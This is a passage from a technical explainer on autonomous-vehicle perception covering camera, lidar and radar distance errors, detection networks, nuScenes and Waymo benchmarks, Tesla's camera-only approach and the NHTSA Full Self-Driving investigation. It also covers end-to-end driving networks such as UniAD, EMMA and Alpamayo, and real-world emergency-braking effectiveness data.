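error in Z ≈ Z² × (error in d) / (f × b).

The error in a distance measured with two cameras grows with the square of the distance. *Pseudo-LiDAR++* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses typical values from the KITTI recording car, a focal length of 721 pixels and a spacing of 0.54 metres between the cameras, whose product is about 389. With these values, a matching mistake of one pixel gives an error of 2,500 / 389 = 6.4 metres at 50 metres, more than the length of a car, and 10,000 / 389 = 25.7 metres at 100 metres. A good matching program is usually accurate to within a fraction of a pixel, but a quarter-pixel mistake still gives an error of 1.6 metres at 50 metres and 6.4 metres at 100.

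Those distances matter on a highway, where a car at 110 km/h that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 67 metres to stop, plus another 15 if it takes half a second to react. Engineers can reduce the error by moving the cameras farther apart, but the width of the car limits this. A longer lens also helps but covers a narrower view. Higher-resolution images help too, but Yurong You and colleagues point out that the computation grows with the cube of the resolution.

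They also found that the errors were systematic. Stereo networks detected cars reliably but placed the whole car too near or too far, by about two metres in one example. *Pseudo-LiDAR for Visual Odometry*, a 2022 paper on estimating a car's own movement from stereo images, discards points beyond 30 metres as too inaccurate.

Many cars, including Tesla's, lack a widely spaced pair of matching cameras and estimate distance mainly from single cameras. A network can learn to use an object's apparent size and the point where it touches the road. But apparent size is ambiguous. At the focal length of KITTI's cameras, an adult 1.7 metres tall at 50 metres and a child 1.2 metres tall at 35 metres are both about 25 pixels high.

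The car's own movement gives its camera a second viewpoint for judging distance, but this works worst for objects straight ahead, which grow in the image but barely shift. A car 100 metres away is about 13 pixels wide. If it is standing still, driving 1.4 metres towards it (a tenth of a second at 50 km/h) makes it about a fifth of a pixel wider.

### What lidar and radar measure

Light travels 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, and a lidar pulse travels out and back, so a timing error of one nanosecond changes the measured distance by 15 centimetres. That error is the same at 10 metres and at 100. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) recorded its data with a lidar accurate to about two centimetres.

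Lidar points thin out with distance. One car's lidar had 32 beams spread over 40 degrees from top to bottom. If the beams were evenly spaced, neighbouring ones were 1.1 metres apart at a distance of 50 metres, and only one or two would hit a standing adult. The lidar's range was at most 70 metres, while the radars on the same car reached up to 250.

A radar can measure an object's speed directly from the change in the frequency of its echo. At the 77 gigahertz that car radars use, an object approaching at 10 metres per second raises the frequency by about 5,100 hertz. The radars on the nuScenes cars measured speed to within 0.1 km/h. A camera has to work out speed by comparing two estimates of distance. If the estimates are taken half a second apart and one is wrong by a metre, the speed is wrong by two metres per second.

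Radar measures speed only towards or away from itself, so it detects almost no movement from a pedestrian crossing at right angles. Older car radars also measured height poorly, so they had trouble distinguishing a stopped car from a bridge or road sign, since all three approach a moving car at the same speed. Designers commonly made the software ignore such echoes to avoid braking at every bridge, which helps explain why cars with radar still ran into stationary vehicles.

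### Networks for lidar points

A convolutional network needs a regular grid, but lidar returns a cloud of points. Early methods flattened the cloud into an image and used hand-designed features. In 2017 Yin Zhou and Oncel Tuzel of Apple published VoxelNet, which learned the features instead. It divided the space ahead of the car into about 1.4 million boxes, each 20 centimetres wide, 20 long and 40 high. A small network turned the points in each box into a list of numbers, and convolutional layers then slid filters through the grid in three dimensions.

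Well over nine tenths of the boxes were empty, and applying three-dimensional filters was slow. VoxelNet took about 225 milliseconds per scan, in which a car at 50 km/h travels three metres. PointPillars, which engineers at the driverless-car company nuTonomy published a year later, replaced the boxes with vertical columns 16 centimetres square. Each column became one position in a flat map of the road from above, so the network could use ordinary two-dimensional filters, which cut the time to 16 milliseconds. A flat map suits road scenes because road users are rarely above one another. On KITTI's middle difficulty level, average precision for three-dimensional boxes around cars rose from 65% to 75%.

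Caesar and colleagues, also at nuTonomy, improved PointPillars by combining ten successive scans, half a second in all, after correcting for the car's own movement. Average precision rose from 21.9% with a single scan to 28.8%, and the average error in speed fell from 1.21 to 0.30 metres per second.

### Moving camera images into a view from above

A flat map suits driving because a car's planner needs to know where things are on the road, and because an object stays the same size anywhere on the map but shrinks with distance in a camera image. In early 2019, researchers at Cornell estimated a distance for every pixel in camera images, converted the pixels into a cloud of points and ran a lidar detector on the result, which they called pseudo-lidar. This change of view raised average precision on KITTI for cars within 30 metres from 22% to 74%, which showed that earlier detectors had made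 poor use of the camera data.

Yurong You and colleagues in the same group then trained the stereo network on errors in distance instead of disparity, so that training would no longer favor nearby objects. They also simulated adding a cheap lidar with only four beams. Four beams are too few to show an object's shape, but each exact measurement can correct the estimated distance of the whole object. In their tests this improved detection by a further 27% in relative terms.

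Lift-Splat-Shoot, a 2020 network by Jonah Philion and Sanja Fidler of Nvidia, doesn't choose a single distance for each pixel. For each one, it estimates how likely each of 41 distances is, from 4 to 44 metres in one-metre steps. It copies the pixel's features to all 41 points along the line of sight and weights each copy by the probability of that distance. If the network gives 20 metres a probability of 70% and 25 metres 30%, the features appear strongly at 20 metres and faintly at 25. The network does this for all six cameras around the car and adds up the features that fall in each half-metre square of a shared map.

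BEVFormer (2022) works in the opposite direction, starting with an empty grid of squares on the road. For each square, it calculates which pixels in which cameras would show that spot at several heights. It gathers features from around those pixels using attention, a technique in which the network learns how much weight to give each part of its input. Each square also uses information from the previous moment's map, so the network can estimate speeds and keep track of an object briefly hidden behind another.

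Developers often train these camera networks using lidar measurements as the correct distances, so a car can benefit from lidar without carrying a lidar sensor.

### Fusing sensors on one map

Early fusion methods attached camera features to individual lidar points, which discarded most of the image data. BEVFusion (MIT, 2022) estimated that with a 32-beam lidar, only about 5% of camera features match a lidar point. BEVFusion turns the camera images into one map and the lidar points into another, overlays them, and runs convolutional layers over both. The two maps do not line up exactly because Lift-Splat's distance estimates are imprecise, and the convolutional layers learn to correct for this.

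In the MIT group's tests, fusion helped most where lidar was weakest. In rain, the fusion detector's average precision was about 70%, compared with about 59% for a detector that used only lidar. Both detectors did much worse at night.

Fusion can also make a system fragile if the network learns to rely on one sensor and that sensor fails. *MambaFusion* (2026) addresses this by randomly hiding one sensor's data during training, with a probability of 15%. *SARFusion* (2026) instead keeps separate camera, lidar and fused predictions and chooses among them according to the scene. Its tests use degraded data that the networks had not trained on, which simulates a sudden fault more fairly than including such data in training would.

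### Occupancy grids

All the detectors above are trained to find kinds of object that people have labelled. An overturned trailer, a mattress or the concrete barrier at Mountain View may not belong to any of these kinds. An occupancy grid divides the space around the car into small cubes and marks each one as full or empty, whatever fills it. Robotics researchers used grids like this with sonar in the 1980s. Neural networks can now predict the grid from camera images, including the parts hidden behind other objects. Tesla showed such a network in 2022.

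A public version of the task, Occ3D, uses cubes 40 centimetres on a side, out to 40 metres from the car. Its correct answers come from combining many lidar scans of each scene. The cubes' labels include "car", "road" and a category for other objects. The winner of a 2023 contest on this data, Nvidia's FB-OCC, used only cameras and had an average overlap of 54% with the correct cubes. That is a demanding measure, since a wall misplaced by one cube can score close to zero. The cubes are too coarse to represent a thin cable or a kerb.

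### Results on nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset

Researchers mostly compare these networks on nuScenes, which nuTonomy released in full in 2019. It has 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore, recorded with six cameras, five radars and one lidar. A detection counts as correct if its centre is within a set distance of the object's true centre, measured along the ground. According to *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026), the organisers average the precision over four such distances (0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres) and ten kinds of object.

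Centre distance was chosen over box overlap because overlap severely penalises small errors in distance. If the predicted box for a 4.5-metre car is one metre too far away, the overlap is 0.64, below KITTI's minimum of 0.7. A pedestrian's predicted box can be off by less than a metre and not overlap the true box at all.

nuScenes also measures five errors on the detections that count as correct: position, size, direction, speed, and attributes such as whether a person is sitting or standing. The nuScenes detection score combines them with average precision:

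score = (5 × average precision + the sum of (1 − error) over the five errors) / 10,

where any error above 1 counts as 1. In 2019 the camera detector MonoDIS and PointPillars had almost the same average precision, 30.4% and 30.5%. MonoDIS worked from single images and got speeds wrong by 1.55 metres per second, so it earned nothing for speed. Its overall score was 38.4%, against 45.3% for PointPillars. The two also found different things. PointPillars was far better on cars (68% against 48%) and pedestrians (60% against 37%). MonoDIS was better on traffic cones and found many more bicycles (24.5% against 1.1%), whose thin frames return few laser points.

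The table shows how much detection on the nuScenes test set has improved with each combination of sensors. ConFusion is the detector in *Control Your Queries* (2026).

| Year | Detector | Sensors | Average precision | nuScenes score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | MonoDIS | Camera | 30.4% | 38.4% |
| 2019 | PointPillars | Lidar | 30.5% | 45.3% |
| 2019 | Megvii | Lidar | 52.8% | 63.3% |
| 2022 | BEVFormer | Camera | 48.1% | 56.9% |
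| 2022 | BEVFusion | Camera and lidar | 70.2% | 72.9% |
| 2023 | Sparse4Dv3 | Camera | 57.0% | 65.6% |
| 2024 | LION | Lidar | 69.8% | 73.9% |
| 2024 | IS-Fusion | Camera and lidar | 73.0% | 75.2% |
| 2026 | ConFusion | Camera and radar | 61.6% | 67.9% |

By 2023 a camera-only network had outscored the best lidar detector of 2019, but newer lidar detectors were still well ahead. Much of the gap comes from errors in judging distance. BEVFormer's correct detections were off by 0.58 metres on average, and BEVFusion's by 0.26. A version of Sparse4Dv3 with a much larger image network reached 66.8%, but it also used images recorded after the moment being scored, which a moving car would not have yet.

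Small differences in the table mean little. *RLG-TPV* (2026) reports that CRN, an earlier camera-radar detector, reached an average precision of 47.3% with its public code, compared with a published figure of 49.0%.

The nuScenes test set somewhat favours lidar because it includes labels only for objects that at least one lidar or radar point hit. A camera gets no credit for detecting a pedestrian that both missed. But the scoring also helps cameras, because it counts cars only within 50 metres and pedestrians within 40, where stereo and single-camera errors are still modest. A good nuScenes score is weak evidence about highway driving, since a car at 110 km/h covers 50 metres in 1.6 seconds and the recording cars averaged 16 km/h.

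The Waymo Open Dataset, released in 2019, has 1,150 scenes of 20 seconds each from San Francisco, Phoenix and Mountain View, recorded with five lidars and five cameras but no radar. A vehicle detection counts as correct only if the predicted and true 3D boxes have an overlap (intersection over union) of at least 0.7. Detectors that use only cameras do badly by this measure. CaDDN, a 2021 detector that used only the front camera, had an average precision of about 5% on vehicles, compared with about 57% for the lidar detector PointPillars.

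Waymo researchers, including the SSD designer Dragomir Anguelov, argued in 2022 that this scoring was too harsh on cameras. They proposed a score that forgives errors along the line of sight up to a set percentage of the object's distance. With a 10% tolerance, the best camera detectors outscored some popular lidar detectors. The result is striking because Waymo is committed to lidar, but a 10% tolerance allows an error of five metres at 50 metres. Planning software could handle that error for a car far ahead in another lane, but much less easily for a stopped car in the self-driving car's lane.

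Adding cameras to lidar raised the TransFusion (2022) detector's score on nuScenes from 65.5% to 68.9%. On the Waymo data the gain was only about half a point, probably because Waymo's lidar is much denser. The value of a second sensor depends a lot on how good the first one is, and Tesla's argument about radar rests on the same point.

### Tesla's case for cameras alone

Tesla stopped fitting forward radar in May 2021 and ultrasonic sensors in 2022, according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026). Tesla engineers reportedly tried to talk Elon Musk out of dropping radar, warning that rain or sun could blind the cameras. Musk had already dismissed lidar at an investor event in 2019.

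Tesla mainly argues that sensors that disagree can be worse than one good sensor. In messages to Electrek's editor, Musk wrote that "vision has become so good that radar actually reduces signal/noise". Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, had shown examples at a conference in June 2021. In one, the radar kept losing track of a car that was braking hard. In another, a bridge made the system slow down unnecessarily.

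The radar Tesla had been using did have this problem. At Williston, Tesla's software braked for an unidentified object only if camera and radar both detected it, a crude way to settle disagreements between them. A network can instead learn how much to trust each sensor. On nuScenes, whose radars are not modern high-resolution ones, ConFusion's average precision was 4.6 points higher than that of Sparse4Dv3, a camera-only detector tested at the same image size. This does not refute Musk, because those networks trained on only about four hours of driving. Tesla's trained on far more, and radar may add less to a stronger camera network, though only Tesla has the data to check this.

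Musk also conceded that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but said that no such radar existed when Tesla made the change. Electrek, which has been sharply critical of Tesla over this, says such radars are now common. If so, noise is at least as good a reason to use a better radar as to use none.

Cost was a strong argument for cameras over lidar in 2019, when You and colleagues put the price of a 64-beam lidar at about $75,000 and a four-beam one at $600. The argument has weakened since, and in late 2024 the Chinese manufacturer Hesai said it would sell its new car lidar for under $200. Even so, a company that sells millions of cars saves a lot by leaving out the lidar, along with its wiring, cleaning and calibration.

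Tesla's third argument is that, because every car it sells has cameras, it can collect data on rare events from its whole fleet. Tesla has said that the fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, and that this lets its software respond safely to any strange scenario "no matter how rare". That is about 200 million miles a day, most of it with people driving. Such a fleet surely helps a network recognise unusual objects and judge distances from weak cues. But when a camera fails to record something, for example because low sun has washed out part of the image, the network can only estimate what was there, however many miles it was trained on.

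### The case for several kinds of sensor

Caesar and colleagues, who worked for a company building driverless cars, argued in 2019 that cameras, lidar and radar fail in different conditions, so a car with all three is less likely to miss something. For example, a camera may clearly show a bicycle that lidar fails to detect.

Waymo builds its cars on this principle. The sixth version of its system, presented in 2024, has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, with overlapping views. The previous version had 29 cameras and five lidars, so Waymo also thinks that extra sensors are not always worthwhile, but it kept all three kinds. How much risk the extra kinds of sensor remove depends on how often different kinds fail at the same time, which is hard to measure.

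Carmakers have chosen different combinations of sensors. Mercedes-Benz used lidar, radar and cameras in Drive Pilot, a system that lets drivers look away from the road in slow highway traffic. The Chinese maker Xpeng left lidar out of a new model in 2024 but kept radar. Volvo made lidar standard on its EX90, then dropped it for the 2026 model year, citing the risk of relying on its supplier. Tesla remains almost the only large carmaker that relies on cameras alone for city driving.

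The case for redundant sensors is strongest for driverless cars, which have no human driver to take over. Driver-assistance systems rely on the driver to watch the road too, but glare and fog impair human eyes as well as cameras. Drivers need an early warning in those conditions, and US regulators have been examining whether Tesla's cars give one.

### The investigation of Full Self-Driving

Full Self-Driving (FSD) is Tesla's driver-assistance system for city streets and highways. On 17 October 2024 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of FSD, PE24031, after four reported crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one of them, in November 2023, a Tesla struck and killed a pedestrian.

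On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, EA26002, the last stage before it either closes a case or presses for a recall. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles and lists nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another. The agency was also looking at six more recent incidents that might be related.

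The alleged defect is in the software meant to detect when the cameras' visibility is too poor and warn the driver. Tesla introduced this software when it began moving to cameras alone. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed similar crashes in which FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. These crashes are relevant to the dispute because forward radar is best at detecting vehicles ahead. They do not prove that radar would have prevented the crashes, since it might have ignored a stationary vehicle.

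Tesla began work on an update to the warning software on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting it to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had sent out the update or to which cars, and was concerned that the new version also failed to warn drivers properly. It suspected there had been more than nine crashes, because Tesla said that gaps in its data kept it from identifying all of them consistently. The nine crashes were among 3.2 million cars, but calculating a crash rate would require knowing how many miles FSD drove in poor visibility.

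NHTSA also noted Tesla's claim, made on an April 2025 earnings call, that its software could now use "direct photon counting" and that this removed the effect of glare. The term refers to using data closer to the camera chip's original readings than a finished picture is. The claim is plausible for moderate glare, because processing a picture discards detail in very bright and very dark areas. But the method cannot help where light has saturated the chip or dust hides the road.

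#### "Radar Saves Us"

On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The fourth concerns "Radar Saves Us", an internal document Tesla had handed over earlier. The agency wrote that the document seemed particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system, and asked for the messages, test records and data behind the document.

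Electrek infers from the title that the document almost certainly contains evidence that radar detects things cameras miss. That guess is reasonable and fits NHTSA's description, but the text is not public. It might describe only a few cases from years ago, or compare radar with a much weaker camera network than Tesla uses now. The test records would show what the evidence is, which is presumably why NHTSA wants them.

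NHTSA also asked for any studies behind Tesla's 2024 change to the alert for impaired cameras, which turned it from red to yellow and removed its chime. It asked what Tesla had done to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and to what extent this had caused the system to miss hazards. The agency listed public statements by Tesla, including one that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and asked whether they implied more capability than the system has.

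Tesla had until 12 August to answer. On 6 August, NHTSA extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including the one about "Radar Saves Us" (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). By early December 2026, no answer about "Radar Saves Us" had become public, and NHTSA had not announced a recall or the end of the investigation.

Even if Tesla has given the answer, it may stay secret. In 2025 the company asked for one whole response to be kept confidential, and no public version exists, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). In March 2026 Tesla asked for the same protection for data on eight of the reported crashes (*Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2026).

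## Networks that perceive and drive in one step, 2022 to 2026

Full Self-Driving, the Tesla system NHTSA is investigating, works differently from the Autopilot of 2016. Version 12, which Tesla began sending to customers in early 2024, replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city driving with a single network trained on millions of video clips, according to its release notes. Other companies and research groups made similar changes between 2022 and 2026.

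In the older design, engineers build each stage separately and decide by hand what it passes to the next. At Tempe, Uber's perception software gave each object a single label. If a classifier rates "other" only slightly more likely than "bicycle", a planner that receives just the label "other" cannot account for the possibility of a bicycle. Engineers also train perception to reduce detection errors in general, so missing a car parked behind a fence may count as much as missing a cyclist who is about to swerve into the car's path.

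A jointly trained network passes long lists of numbers, called features, from stage to stage. Training compares the path the network plans with the path a human driver took, and gradient descent adjusts the weights of every stage to reduce the difference. The layers that process the images therefore learn to keep information that helps with planning. Nvidia's DAVE-2 learned to steer this way in 2016 but had no separate stages. Many newer designs keep recognisable stages and also train them on labelled objects and lanes.

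### UniAD

A research group at Shanghai AI Laboratory and its partners published the best-known design of this kind, UniAD. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls it a conceptual turning point. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*, started from BEVFormer's view from above and added five stages:

1. The tracking stage represents each road user by a query, a list of numbers that gathers matching information from the view from above. Some queries look for new objects and others follow known ones from moment to moment. One extra query represents the car itself.
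2. The mapping stage finds lanes, dividers, crossings and the drivable area.
3. The motion stage combines the queries with one another and with the map, and forecasts several possible paths for each road user. A cyclist's forecast can therefore take account of a van blocking the lane.
4. The occupancy stage forecasts which squares of the map will be full over the next few seconds.
5. The planning stage takes the car's own query and a command (left, right or straight on) and produces a path for the next three seconds.

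Before the car would use the path, a further calculation shifts it to minimise

cost = A × (distance from the original path) + B × (penalty for being close to squares forecast to be full),

where A and B are weights that the designers set. This calculation runs only when the network is driving, not during training.

To find out what each stage contributed, the group trained versions of the network with some stages missing and compared them on nuScenes.

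| Version | Average distance from the human driver's path | Average collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Planning stage only | 1.13 m | 0.77% |
| All stages side by side, sharing only image features | 1.15 m | 0.94% |
| Tracking, mapping and motion feed the planner | 1.01 m | 0.72% |
| All stages feed the planner (UniAD) | 1.00 m | 0.43% |

Training the stages side by side did not help planning, so the gain came from letting the planner use the other stages' outputs. Adding the occupancy forecast barely changed the planned path's distance from the human driver's path but cut collisions by 40%. Perception hardly improved. UniAD scored 35.8% on tracking, against 34.8% for a network trained only to track, and it scored slightly lower on finding lanes than a network trained only on maps.

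In one scene, UniAD planned a reasonable path even though its tracker had missed an object. UniAD failed mainly in rare situations, such as those with large trucks and trailers.

### Why a blind network scored well

UniAD's scores come from open-loop testing on recorded drives. The test measures how far the network's planned path is from the one the human driver took, and the plan does not affect what happens next in the recording. The survey *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) pointed out that nobody had shown UniAD controlling a car, even in simulation.

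In May 2023, researchers at the Chinese company Baidu tested a small network that received only the car's recent motion, such as its past positions and speed, and no camera or lidar data. They reported in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023) that the network's average path error was about 20% lower than that of planners that used perception.

The nuScenes cars drove slowly, so their movement over the next three seconds is easy to predict. If a driver speeds up by 0.2 metres per second every second, a prediction of constant speed will be wrong by 0.9 metres after three seconds. UniAD's average error at that point was 1.65 metres. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) confirmed that the car's own motion dominated these scores, and attributed this to an unbalanced set of recordings. A network that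 always predicts the car will keep going will do badly in the rare recording where a pedestrian steps out, but this hardly affects its average.

A low path error on nuScenes is almost no evidence that a network perceives the road well. Comparisons between versions of UniAD are better evidence, especially the fall in collisions, but the other road users in those tests could not react to the car.

### Testing in simulation

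In closed-loop testing, the simulator carries out each of the network's actions, computes what the cameras would then see and runs the network again, so small errors can build up as they do on a road. DAVE-2's simulator was a simple version of this.

If the car changes lanes in front of a replayed vehicle, that vehicle drives on as it did in the recording, while a real driver would probably brake. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Waymo compares replay to stepping into a video and says it uses simulated traffic that reacts. Reactive traffic is more realistic if the simulated drivers behave like real ones, which developers also have to check.

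### Tesla and Wayve

Tesla trains perception, planning and control together. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads the company's work on self-driving software, gave the reason in a post reported in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*: "the gradients flow all the way from controls to sensor inputs". He argued that this teaches the network judgements that are hard to write as rules, such as whether to drive through a large puddle or briefly enter the oncoming lane to avoid it.

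Tesla's network can also produce outputs that people can inspect. According to Tesla commentator Sawyer Merritt's summary of a 2025 talk by Elluswamy, engineers can ask the network why it made a decision. These outputs help with debugging but do not drive the car. If they show a pedestrian, that is evidence that the shared features contain information about the pedestrian, but not that the network used that information to choose the path.

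The British company Wayve also uses one large network, which it develops for carmakers to put in their own vehicles. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, described generality as the main benefit. The company says its system can adapt to a new vehicle or city in weeks. A car that depends on a detailed map needs one for every new city, so adapting that quickly would be a large saving if the car then drove well enough.

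### Waymo's EMMA and its later foundation model

Hwang, Xu and colleagues at Waymo (2024) built EMMA, an experimental driving network, on Gemini, Google's general-purpose model for text and images. EMMA took camera images, a command such as "turn left" and the car's recent positions, and wrote the planned path as coordinates in text. It could also list objects and lanes this way, so a pedestrian about nine metres ahead and three to the side might appear as the numbers 9.01 and 3.22.

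EMMA's average path error on nuScenes was 0.32 metres when it started from Gemini's weights, compared with 0.37 metres when the same network started from random weights. The randomly started version did no better than a network without cameras, which had an error of 0.35 metres in the same comparison.

On Waymo's own recordings, training EMMA to write its reasons along with the path improved the path by 6.7%. Naming the important objects and the driving decision accounted for most of the gain, while describing the weather and the road added nothing. Writing the path before the reasons made no significant difference, so the benefit probably comes from learning to produce reasons during training, and engineers should be wary of treating the text as the cause of the path.

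EMMA could not use lidar or radar, and it needed more computation than conventional networks. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a later design that addresses both problems. A fast part combines camera, lidar and radar readings, and a slower part built with Gemini uses camera images to interpret unusual scenes. A third part uses their outputs to forecast traffic and plan the car's path. Waymo trains the three parts together, then uses this large network to teach a smaller one that runs in the car.

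Waymo's examples of unusual scenes include a burning vehicle and a police officer directing traffic by hand at a crash. The lane beside a burning vehicle may be physically clear, but the language-trained part of the system can recommend turning around or taking another route. Waymo says such models are too slow to control a car directly and estimate positions poorly, so they only provide guidance to the faster part. It has given no figures for how often that guidance is right.

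### Nvidia's Alpamayo

In late 2025 Nvidia published *Alpamayo-R1*, which describes a network that writes a short explanation before planning a path. The team trained it on 80,000 hours of driving and then on 700,000 clips with explanations that tied each decision to something visible, such as braking for a stop sign. On hard recorded scenes, its planned paths were off by an average of 0.87 metres over six seconds, compared with 0.99 metres for a version trained without explanations. Both averages count only the best of six proposed paths for each scene, but a car has to choose one.

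The team also tested the network on 75 difficult scenes in simulation, with other road users replayed from recordings. Explanations cut the share of scenes in which the car left the road from 17% to 11%. The share with close encounters fell from 4% to 3%, or about one scene. The average distance between close encounters that were the car's own fault was almost unchanged (0.87 km against 0.86 km). This is reasonable evidence that explanations helped the car stay on the road, but not that they helped it avoid other road users.

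When the team rewarded the network only for the quality of its explanations, the explanations improved, but its paths became less accurate and matched the explanations less often. The team then added rewards for good paths and for paths that matched the explanations.

The full system took 99 milliseconds to respond in a test car. A car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres in that time. Its August 2026 successor, Alpamayo 2 Super, has 34 billion weights and is mainly meant to run in data centres and train smaller networks for cars. Nvidia reports that it averaged 1.50 km between failures on 913 simulated scenes, compared with 1.37 km for a version less than a third of its size, though the margins of error overlap.

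### What engineers can inspect

| System | Perception outputs | Use while driving |
|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | None | None |
| UniAD | Objects, lanes, forecasts and occupied squares | Feed the planner, and move the path away from obstacles |
| Tesla, version 12 onwards | Extra outputs for engineers | None |
| EMMA | Objects and lanes as text | Important objects can appear in the written reasons |
| Waymo's foundation model | Objects, their attributes and the road layout | A separate check of each planned path |
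| Alpamayo | Written reasons, and in the 2026 version boxes around objects | The network writes its reasons before planning the path |

### More data and larger networks

Companies have a practical reason to prefer large, jointly trained networks, which is that they expect them to keep improving with more data. Waymo tested part of this idea on 447,000 hours of human driving. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, trained 84 networks, the largest with 118 million weights, to predict how traffic would move. The prediction error followed

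error = a × C^b + floor,

where C is the amount of computation used in training and b is negative, so the error falls towards a floor as C grows. The best size of network grew in proportion to C^0.63 and the best number of training examples to C^0.44. With ten times the computation, the best choice is therefore a network about 4.3 times as large and 2.8 times as many examples.

The best driving networks were about 50 times smaller than language models trained with the same amount of computation. This suits a car's limited computing power, but it means that progress depends heavily on collecting more driving data. Ten miles of another vehicle's recorded movements were only as useful for training as two to three miles of the recording car's own.

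Waymo then used the networks to drive in simulation, where failures also fell as training computation grew. Earlier research had often found that path errors on recordings were a poor guide to driving in simulation. The results probably differ because the earlier studies compared networks of different designs, while Waymo changed only the scale of one design. Path error may therefore be useful for comparing versions of the same network, even though it was misleading for the blind network.

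The study's networks received a list of objects, lanes and traffic lights that the perception system had already produced, so a larger network could not recover a pedestrian missing from the list. The failure count included collisions as well as cases where the network drove much further or less far than the human did.

It is unclear how long more training data will keep improving these networks. EMMA was still improving when trained on all 24 million of Waymo's examples, but in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), networks trained to imitate drivers gained little after about 20,000 scenes. Baniodeh and colleagues could not tell whether the floor on their models' error came from the unpredictability of traffic or from limits in their data.

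### Tracing a missed pedestrian

The safety argument for joint training is that an early mistake does less damage when later stages receive more than a label. The Tempe crash shows how much harm a badly chosen interface between stages can do. *AutoMoT* (2026) credits UniAD's joint training with reducing the build-up of errors, and UniAD's lower collision rate on recorded drives supports this. The paper adds that such networks still struggle with rare scenes.

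But investigators could reconstruct that failure only because the software recorded a label and a predicted path at every step. If a network without such outputs fails to brake for a pedestrian, its image layers may have missed her, it may have wrongly predicted that she would stop, or it may have learned not to brake in similar scenes. These faults need different fixes. Uber could rewrite the rule that discarded Elaine Herzberg's earlier positions, but changing a large network usually means retraining it, which can alter how it drives in other situations. Some researchers try to extract such information from the network afterwards, and *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* uses this approach to link planning mistakes to errors in the network's internal predictions.

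Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that Waymo had tried pure end-to-end systems and that they could not "meet our safety bar at the scale that we operate". His claim deserves some weight because Waymo has more experience of driverless operation than its rivals. But he gave no figures for the comparison, and Axios noted that Waymo has an interest in a standard that favours its own design.

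Waymo instead trains the network jointly but adds a separate system in the car that checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws and can block an unsafe one. This system could catch a path that cuts too close to a cyclist the car has detected. It could catch a path towards a pedestrian the car has missed only if it has its own way of finding objects, and Waymo's descriptions don't make clear whether it does.

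## What perception does well and badly in cars on the road

Far more people rely on perception in ordinary cars than in driverless ones. Nearly every new car sold in the United States has automatic emergency braking, which uses a camera, radar or both to detect a vehicle ahead and brakes if a crash is about to happen and the driver has not reacted. Many versions also brake for pedestrians. Millions of these cars have been on the road for years, so researchers can use crash records to measure how much the feature helps.

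### Emergency braking in ordinary cars

The largest studies come from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers and NHTSA pool their data and the research organisation MITRE analyses it. For PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), nine carmakers supplied records of the features fitted to 98 million cars of model years 2015 to 2023. MITRE matched these records to police reports from 16 states and found that 7.7 million of the cars had been in crashes.

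Simply counting crashes per car would mislead, because people who buy better-equipped cars may drive more, or more carefully. MITRE instead compared crashes that a feature could prevent with control crashes that it should not affect. For emergency braking, the first kind is running into the vehicle in front, and a natural control is being hit from behind. In its simplest form, the calculation is

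reduction = 1 − (R₁ / C₁) / (R₀ / C₀),

where R counts the preventable crashes and C the control crashes, with the feature (1) and without it (0). If cars without the feature had 1,000 crashes of each kind, and cars with it had 400 preventable crashes and 800 control crashes, the reduction would be 1 − 0.5 / 1, or 50%. The table gives the main results.

| Feature | Crashes it should prevent | Reduction, all crashes | Reduction, moderate or worse injuries |
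|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | Running into the vehicle ahead | 49.1% | 55.3% |
| Pedestrian emergency braking | Hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or similar | 8.5% (injury crashes only) | 7.9% |
| Lane departure warning and lane keeping | Leaving the road | 5.3% | 9.2% |
| The same with lane centring | Leaving the road | 4.4% | 10.6% |

Automatic emergency braking cuts rear-end crashes by about half, and the effect has grown. MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025) puts the reduction at 46% for 2015 to 2017 models and 52% for 2021 to 2023 models. These figures probably understate the effect of a system that is switched on, because the researchers knew whether a car had a feature but not whether the driver had turned it off. This matters most for lane features. When the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body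 funded by US insurers, checked cars that owners had brought in for service, only about half had their lane systems on.

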